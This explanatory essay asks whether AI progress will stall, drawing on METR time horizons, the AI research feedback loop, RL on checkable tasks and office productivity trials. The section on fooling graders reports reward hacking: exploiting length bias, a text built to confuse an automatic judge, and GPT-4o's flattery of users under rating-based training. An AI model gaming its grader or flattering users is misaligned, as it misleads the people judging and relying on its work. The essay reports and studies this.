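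GPT-5's release in August 2025 renewed doubts about progress. In a *New Yorker* essay, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that developers had turned to refining their models after larger ones stopped bringing large gains. He outlined a future in which many people use AI for limited chores, such as summarising a report or drafting an agenda, while programming and academic work change a great deal. His forecast is close to the plateau scenario, though he expected capabilities to keep improving slowly.

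Within 13 months, the 50% horizon rose from GPT-5's three and a half hours to about a working week, which is hard to call gradual. Some of the disappointment also came from measurement. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, then raised the estimate by 55% using a larger set of tasks. Newport was right that programming would change, but what happened to ordinary office work is a separate question.

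A narrower prediction from the same month proved accurate. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's first scores for GPT-5 on a forum. Another user replied that the scores were strong evidence against the scenario in AI 2027, which required an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The user doubted that any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, so the user was right about AI 2027's pace. But a plateau would have required the 50% horizon to stop growing too, and it more than doubled.

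Forecasts by people who took rapid progress seriously have also been too low. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted METR's 50% record for the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 in case growth had sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered her forecasts for software much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Astra's working week is near the top of her range with several months of the year left. Her forecast was not far off, since she had given a one-in-five chance to anything above 40 hours, but she again expected too little progress.

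### How much the failed predictions count

A run of failed predictions lowers the odds of the next one, but by less than it may seem. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. It assumes that a stall has the same chance of starting each year, and that before seeing any evidence, every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After $n$ years without a stall, the chance of getting through another $k$ years without one is

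$$\frac{n + 1}{n + k + 1}$$

After four years of continued progress, from 2023 to 2026, the rule gives a 17% chance that a stall starts in 2027 and a 38% chance that one starts by the end of 2029. These aren't serious forecasts, because the rule ignores everything known about chips, data and training methods. They do show that four good years are a short record, and a plateau could still come after years of mistaken warnings.

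Why the predictions failed matters more than how many failed. In 2024 and 2025, sceptics saw one source of improvement weakening and inferred that models would soon stop improving, but developers found gains elsewhere. This is strong evidence against any new forecast that relies on a single shortage, such as a lack of human text. It is much weaker evidence against a forecast that gives reasons why pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute should all weaken together, because no such forecast has been tested yet.

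Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that an experiment showing a failure is evidence about the model tested on that date, while a demonstrated ability still counts later because newer models add to it. Apple's puzzle results from June 2025 are a good example of evidence that quickly becomes outdated. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that the trend could still stop. According to thezvi, who expects very fast progress, past forecasting errors matter less than what happens next.

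Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress, which in 2025 was about 65% of that in AI 2027. Since 2022, results have stayed in the wide range between that scenario and the plateau predictions, with models improving quickly but without an intelligence explosion.

### How AI could speed up AI research

Some people expect a feedback loop to push progress out of that range in the coming years. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement, in which AI in effect builds itself and its abilities grow explosively. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps. More capable models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces still more capable models.

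Whether the loop accelerates depends on a race between two quantities. Suppose capability rises in equal steps, and each step multiplies the effective research effort by $e$. New ideas also get harder to find, so each step requires $d$ times as much effort as the one before. If one step takes time $T$, then

$$T_{\text{next}} = T \times \frac{d}{e}$$

In the following invented cases, the first step takes a year and research effort doubles with each step.

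| Step | Ideas get harder slowly ($d = 1.5$) | Ideas get harder at the same rate ($d = 2$) | Ideas get harder quickly ($d = 3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 12 months | 41 months |

In the left-hand column, the steps get shorter so fast that any number of them would, in theory, fit into four years. In practice, something else, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress first. In the right-hand column, the loop dies out, and progress slows even though AI does more research than ever.

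Chips are the most plausible bottleneck, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. If AI makes a share $p$ of the research process $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

If a project is half thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments, AI that makes the first half 12 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. An impressive speed-up can therefore come shortly before the point where better AI stops helping, unless the AI also reduces the number of experiments needed.

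Checking results can become a bottleneck too. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a scientific field to work on but no research ideas, and within weeks had more output than they could review in months. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work. AI developers have an advantage over most scientists because they can often test a training idea by running a benchmark, but their chips then have to do more of the checking.

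### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how strong this loop is comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on how efficiently Anthropic trained its models, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

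METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious explanation, did not cause the change.

METR's broader estimate is a rough doubling in the speed of progress, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports some of the reasons for the uncertainty. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. But if AI takes over more of the research, future progress could be faster than the estimate.

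METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is also very uncertain. If Anthropic's speed had doubled, for example, an 80% share would mean that the company would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Anthropic's staff mostly use the models as assistants and don't yet leave them to do research alone. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, as the example of waiting for experiments suggests.

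Anthropic's own published estimates were lower because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to thezvi, the technical report for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more six weeks earlier, and the one for Haiku 5.5 later put it at about 1.7. Cotra believes the company has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy, whereas according to Naam, Anthropic says it will soon reach the point where AI doubles its pace. With estimates of 1.7 and 1.9 and intervals as wide as METR's, that disagreement is mostly about which models to count.

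The larger problem is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself called for far more concrete evidence. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, and the company was preparing to go public at the time.

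We still have some reasons to trust METR's judgement. In May, METR (2026) had publicly criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence on AI research, including a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR's researchers also hadn't expected to find much acceleration. This makes a wishful reading of the evidence less likely, but it doesn't replace the missing data.

METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in ideas, chips or data would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed without a shortage of experiments rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He still considers it plausible that a lack of chips will slow the loop later. He also allows that many new methods may emerge only in larger training runs, though he counts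 METR's failure to find bottlenecks as evidence against this. The report persuaded him that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but it raised his odds of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

OpenAI's figures suggest a weaker loop, in which an elevenfold increase in AI labour has so far come with a modest increase in the pace of measured progress. Its agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months to keep the best coding agents. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's estimate of 14. The two estimates cover different periods and may cover different models, and work done by agents this autumn will affect scores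 only later. OpenAI's specialists also say that people supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Progress would not plateau if the loop at Anthropic weakened and the company returned to its earlier pace. That was the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when reasoning models first appeared and time horizons grew from minutes to hours. Frontier models would stall only if the older sources of progress also ran out, even though developers now have far more AI labour to look for new ones.

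## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement and writing

Most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from checkable tasks, but office work involves many judgement tasks, such as deciding whether a proposed project is worth doing. Most people who expect progress to continue believe that gains on checkable tasks will carry over to judgement tasks, perhaps with a delay. Many sceptics doubt this, and if they are right, progress could plateau in much of office work even if it continues in mathematics.

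### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

A common version of reinforcement learning (RL) has a model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt a value:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group. Suppose a model tries to prove a theorem eight times, and two of the proofs pass an automatic check. Those two score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then pushes the model towards each proof that passed with a strength of 0.75, and away from each one that failed with a strength of 0.25.

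The method needs a huge number of scores. A computer can check a short proof in seconds, but someone who takes 20 minutes to assess a report would need more than 160 years of full-time work to assess a million of them. Different people would also give the same report different scores, so part of the training would push the model in random directions. Some results take months to judge, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

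Automatic checks usually cover only part of a task. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a brief summary of METR's research, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. They cited poor code quality and broken project conventions. Programming therefore involves judgement too, and a model that learns only to pass tests will miss some of what maintainers want.

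It is harder to show that checkability explains which tasks models are good at. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. The forum post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* found little or no evidence of such patterns in METR's data, though its author mostly blames the data and the method. METR's original tasks are a poor test of this explanation because a computer can score all of them. METR itself acknowledged, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*, that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and to reduce the need for value judgements.

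### How models learn to fool a grader

Developers try to extend RL to prose by having another model grade it, often using a rubric that lists criteria for a good answer. A rubric for meeting minutes might award three points for recording every decision and two for naming the person responsible for each, and deduct five for including something nobody said. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with rubrics on medical and scientific questions and got better results than when the grader gave each answer only an overall rating.

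Rubrics work because many parts of a judgement task become checkable once someone has written them down. However, a rubric leaves out anything its writer didn't think of or couldn't put into words. For example, meeting minutes can meet a rubric that requires every decision to be recorded correctly and still be unfair to whoever lost the argument.

Graders also reward qualities that have little to do with good writing. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, studied a test in which GPT-4 chose the better of two answers. A model asked to write at greater length won 64% of comparisons against its own normal answers, but the same model won 23% when asked to be brief. They added a correction for length, but graders have other weaknesses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues designed a text to confuse the grader and used a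 fake model that gave this text in reply to every question. The fake model won 86.5% of comparisons even with the correction.

RL makes this problem worse because it finds whatever the grader rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large grader to stand in for human judgement, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then optimised answers for the small graders. When they generated many answers and kept the one a small grader liked best, the true improvement followed this formula:

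$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$R$ is the improvement as measured by the large grader, and $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write. $\alpha$ is the initial benefit of following the small grader, and $\beta$ is how quickly its mistakes reduce that benefit. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, quality peaks at $d = 5$ and returns to its starting level at $d = 10$, even though the small grader's scores keep rising. RL produced a similar rise and fall.

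An imperfect grader is therefore still useful, provided developers stop training before quality falls. Larger graders and graders trained on more data let them train for longer before that happened. This is a reason to expect judgement to improve more slowly than mathematics, where a proof checker stays accurate however long training lasts, but not a reason to expect no improvement.

Human ratings have the same weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree as easily as it learns to be helpful.

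As recently as 2025, language models were poor at grading prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of two texts was better written, and models that were excellent at reasoning barely did better than chance. The researchers then trained a specialised grader on edits by professional writers, and it reached 74% accuracy. Being good at mathematics evidently hadn't made the models good at judging prose, but a fairly modest amount of expert work helped a great deal.

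### METR's tests of judgement

In November 2026, METR added judgement tasks relevant to AI research to its tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The arguments may have come from LMCA, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) had used to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September.

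The philosophical task matters for training as well as for measurement. If models can't yet recognise good arguments as well as people can, they can't reliably grade other models that are learning to argue. Developers can pay people to grade instead, but then they lose most of the speed that makes RL so effective in mathematics.

A year ago, METR rated the best models' designs on the evaluation task "clearly below the bar". It now rates those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful. One possible explanation is that a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth the time it takes to run. Two ratings a year apart don't establish a trend, but they are evidence against the idea that judgement has stopped improving.

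METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

An earlier METR experiment suggests that an automatic score isn't always enough for models to make large gains on a task. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimised version. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

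Anyone can time a training run, so this is among the easiest research tasks to check. But a competitor still has to decide which ideas are worth testing, and two of the most active volunteers told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and the newest ones may do better.

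### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's November report on its research agents shows how models perform on tasks that staff need done. From March to October 2026, the agents' unaided success rate doubled on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also estimated success rates by type of work. The table adds rates from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which also gives rates for three broad categories.

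| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

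Agents did much better at communication than at building infrastructure, even though programmers can test code. This suggests that checkability isn't all that matters. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because communication tasks may be shorter or easier, and small errors may be more likely to make code fail than to make a colleague reject a summary. To be useful, though, an agent only has to meet the standard people apply to the work, and that standard is fairly low for much everyday writing.

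The success rates also need some caution. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. If staff began handing over harder work, the figures understate the improvement. They overstate it if staff learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. In OpenAI's September data, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

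Agents rarely did high-level planning in that period. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the models at choosing promising ideas and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing.

### Naam's case that real work lags the benchmarks

Naam also uses Google's data to argue that METR's chart overstates what AI can do at work. Google published data similar to OpenAI's with its Gemini 4 Argon model. At an 80% success rate, a projection of METR's time horizon was 41 times Google's own figure for the same models, compared with 33 times for OpenAI. Against the best models available on September 1, the gap for Google was 177-fold, which implies a horizon of about 9 minutes, close to OpenAI's 12 minutes. The similar results at the two companies make it less likely that the short horizon is a quirk of how OpenAI measures success.

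Naam also lists the objection that the ECI, from which he projected the METR horizon, may not be the right measure. That could shrink the gap a lot, but even an 80% horizon of three hours would be 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. He can't test the reply that Anthropic may be ahead very well, because the company hasn't published comparable data. Of the three replies, the one about impossible tasks is the strongest.

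Much of the improvement at OpenAI also doesn't show up in the 80% horizon. The table below gives rough estimates of both horizons, using the same kind of curve as METR. The estimates are based on assumed task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
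| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These horizons are very uncertain because they are based on only two groups of tasks, and the 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far below the range the data cover. But the horizons are consistent with Naam's 12 minutes, and they show how he and OpenAI can both be right. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed.

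This pattern would appear if agents were getting much better at some kinds of work but still failed at others, however short the task. A user who doesn't know in advance which tasks will fail has to check everything, so they can save much less time than they would expect from the success rate. Some of the failures may be on tasks that nobody could do. The rest could be the start of a stall in judgement, or ordinary weaknesses that the next generation of models won't have.

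Naam doesn't predict a plateau. In an earlier essay, *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argued that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but he also expected very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology.

### Blind comparisons of professional documents

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best evidence that gains carry over to written work, because people judge the results. Professionals in 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work. The tasks include legal briefs, nursing care plans, engineering drawings and sales presentations, and take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which.

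| Model | Release | Comparisons the model won or tied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83% |

The scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from OpenAI's own announcements, and the company has an interest in reporting high scores, but the rise is too large to dismiss. It happened as reasoning models became dominant. That timing doesn't prove that training in mathematics and programming caused the rise, because developers were also training models directly on spreadsheets, slides and other office documents.

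GDPval leaves out part of what makes real work difficult. Its instructions are complete, the model receives the files it needs, and it gets only one attempt, with no chance to ask questions or respond to comments. When the researchers gave GPT-5 shorter instructions and left it to work out more of the context, it did worse. Lee points out that in real workplaces it isn't always clear what needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. The professionals in GDPval agreed with one another on only 71% of comparisons, so they would probably disagree about many real documents too.

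*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave a far lower estimate of what AI could do in the autumn of 2025. The test used 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours, and the average was almost 29 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later raised the record to 3.75%, or nine projects.

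A model could do well on GDPval and still fail almost every project in the index, because a client needs all the parts of a project to work. If a project had ten parts and a model had a 70% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the whole project less than 3% of the time. Many of the projects involve video, sound or 3D design, and are weak evidence about writing. The few that agents completed successfully were mostly audio and image work, along with some writing and data collection. All of these results predate the models of 2026, so they don't measure how well current agents would do.

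### Tasks with fixed ceilings and tasks without

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) helps show which abilities better training methods improve. Zhang and colleagues used several thousand mostly open models to estimate the best score a developer could realistically expect for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, which only about 2% of models exceed. Khatri and colleagues used the same kind of curve, but with RL compute instead of pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period, then checked whether later models stayed within it. If better training methods let models of the same size do better, more than about 2% of the later models would score above the curve.

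| Benchmark | Attainable score at $10^{24}$ operations | Did later models beat the curve? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | Somewhat |
| BBH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 70% | No |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56% | No |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 54% | Yes |
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 54% | No |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 42% | No |

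New training methods kept raising the attainable score in mathematics but did little for four of the other five benchmarks. This gives the sceptics some support, since gains in one field mostly failed to spread. But a computer can score all six benchmarks, and several of the four with little improvement test reasoning. The results therefore don't show a divide between checkable tasks and judgement tasks, or between reasoning and writing.

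The ceilings also apply only to models with a given amount of pretraining compute, and on these benchmarks more compute generally raises the attainable score until the curve levels off. The main comparison ends in March 2025, when few open models had gone through much RL on reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise the curves. Their results are good evidence that progress can be uneven for a while, but weak evidence about how long that lasts.

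### Whether writing is still the easy part

The plateau scenario assumes that writing is easy for language models and reasoning is hard. That was a fair description of GPT-4o. Since then, models have gone from failing high-school exams to proving new theorems, while improvement in their prose has been much less obvious.

Experts have often been unimpressed by model prose. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and leading models to imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models worked only from prompts, expert readers preferred the human writing by odds of roughly 8 to 1. Other readers had mixed opinions.

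When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts came to favour the model's writing by odds of almost 2 to 1, and thought it matched the author's style much better. The extra training had removed many of the clichés and other habits that make AI writing easy to recognise. This training cost a median of $81 per author.

This result makes it unlikely that language models are inherently bad at prose. Much of the weakness seems to come from training a single model to please everyone, and developers can correct at least some of it cheaply if they have good examples to train on. But imitating a known author in a short passage is easier than deciding what a long report should say, which depends on what the readers already know and what they need to do. Style training doesn't give a model that information.

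The scenario's assumption is still mostly right for routine writing. An email confirming a meeting needs only competent prose, which models could write years ago. At the highest level of skill, the order has reversed. Models now solve mathematical problems that few people can, but experts have found their ordinary prose worse than a good writer's. Someone who asks only for emails may see no progress in either mathematics or writing.

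It is harder to tell whether performance on judgement tasks is catching up with performance on checkable ones, partly because the gap in scores can stay the same while both improve. For example, if judgement scores followed the same path as checkable ones a year behind, and both rose by 14 ECI points a year on the curve described earlier, the gap would stay at 14 points.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
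|---|---|---|---|
| Score on checkable tasks | 50% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Score on judgement tasks | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| Gap in percentage points | 44 | 44 | 5 |

By the second year, the judgement score had risen from 6% to 50%, but an observer who looked only at the gap might conclude that judgement was stuck. Only flat scores on the judgement tasks themselves would be evidence of a stall.

Evidence of a lasting gap between checkable tasks and judgement is hard to find so far. METR's ratings of evaluation designs rose within a year, and GDPval scores rose a lot between 2024 and early 2026. The best argument for a lasting gap is that models still depend on people to choose goals and notice bad ideas, and developers have no cheap way to train those skills. But a pretraining specialist at OpenAI told the company that, although he was better than the models at recognising which ideas deserved attention,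 he wasn't at all confident that this would remain true for long.

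## Whether gains in routine writing would continue if models stopped improving

If frontier models stopped improving, the time offices save on routine writing would probably keep growing for several years, because many workers still make little use of the models they already have. The savings would then level off. Most of the evidence comes from models far weaker than those of December 2026, so it is a poor guide to how much time the newest ones could save. But it shows how much people gained from a given model, and how much that gain depended on how they used it.

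Writing is the main thing people ask ChatGPT for at work, according to a representative sample of conversations cited in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026).

### What GPT-3.5 could already do

The best-known experiment on office writing, reported in Noy and Zhang's *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, took place in early 2023. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up took both groups the same effort.

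People without ChatGPT took an average of 27 minutes to complete the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or 40% less time. Experienced professionals graded the texts without knowing who had used ChatGPT, and gave that group's work 18% higher marks. The study appeared in *Science* that July, according to MIT News.

Participants added little to what the model wrote. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted its first draft unedited, and those who edited spent about three minutes on it. Their grades were no better than those of raw ChatGPT output. A model now four years old could handle this kind of writing almost alone, which suggests that many offices don't need a better model to save time.

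The tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well, though. A short prompt could describe each completely, and none required precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks later, participants who used ChatGPT in their real jobs rated its usefulness 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in the experiment. About a third of those who didn't use it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products. A stronger model would lack that information too, unless someone connected it to the company's files.

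### Email in 66 companies

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, a language model that is built into Microsoft's programs for email, documents and meetings and has access to a company's files. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 workers for the study, and about half of the workers, chosen at random, received Copilot for six months. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft, but they measured time with software logs instead of asking people how much time they had saved.

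Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. A Copilot licence reduced that by 1.3 hours. Dillon and colleagues also estimated that workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. The larger estimate attributes the whole effect to these regular users, so it is too high if less frequent users also saved time.

Dillon and colleagues give a smaller figure in a revised version of the paper. In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of licence holders who used the tool spent two fewer hours a week on email. That is about 17% of their original email time, less than half the percentage saving in Noy and Zhang's experiment.

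Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, so they did a similar amount of email work in less time. Their meetings didn't get shorter, even though summarising meetings was the most common use of Copilot. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they answered email. Shortening a meeting requires everyone's agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

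### Three British reports on one product

British civil servants tried Copilot in late 2024, and three official evaluations came to different conclusions. The most optimistic, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. Users estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The Service calculated that this would amount to 13 working days a year.

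The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without licences, adjusting for differences such as job role and keenness on AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. But staff got licences by volunteering or through a colleague's nomination, so the users may still have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure.

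The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is the most sceptical of the three. The department had 1,000 licences and asked users to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. If users didn't use the result, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss.

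| Task | Average hours saved before adjustment | Average hours saved after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Editing a document | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making a presentation | 0.8 | 0 |

The adjustment hardly affects drafting, but it halves the saving on research summaries and removes the saving on presentations. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful. But without it, a department could appear to save time by producing documents that nobody needs.

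The department also watched 11 employees do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately than the others and took about 13 minutes, compared with 42. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 19, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the others scored 5. Eleven people are too few to establish much, but the slides show why time saved can be a misleading measure when quality falls.

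The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement. These findings don't directly contradict the 26-minute estimate, because people can save time on particular tasks without their department getting more done. The three reports overlap because both departments took part in the larger trial, and all three rely mainly on people's own estimates.

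### Why pay and hours didn't change in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including office clerks, journalists and legal professionals. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, then compared how pay and hours had changed for users and non-users since ChatGPT's release. After two years, the average difference was close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2%.

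Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports that in a 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, chatbot users saved 3% of their time on average, and 3–7% of the productivity gain reached them as higher pay. At those rates, pay would rise by at most about 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect. The lack of a visible effect on pay is therefore weak evidence about whether chatbots save time.

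It is also weak evidence about output. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company accounts after 2022, so they couldn't test whether employers were producing more. But 85% of chatbot users said they had spent the saved time on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks. Doing those other tasks could raise output without changing anyone's recorded hours.

Some of the other tasks existed only because of the chatbots. Of the new AI-related tasks that workers described, 35% involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% still reported new tasks, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

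### Errors and the cost of checking

People have to check what models write because models make mistakes, and if models stopped improving, they might keep making the same mistakes at the same rate. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and major accuracy errors in 20%.

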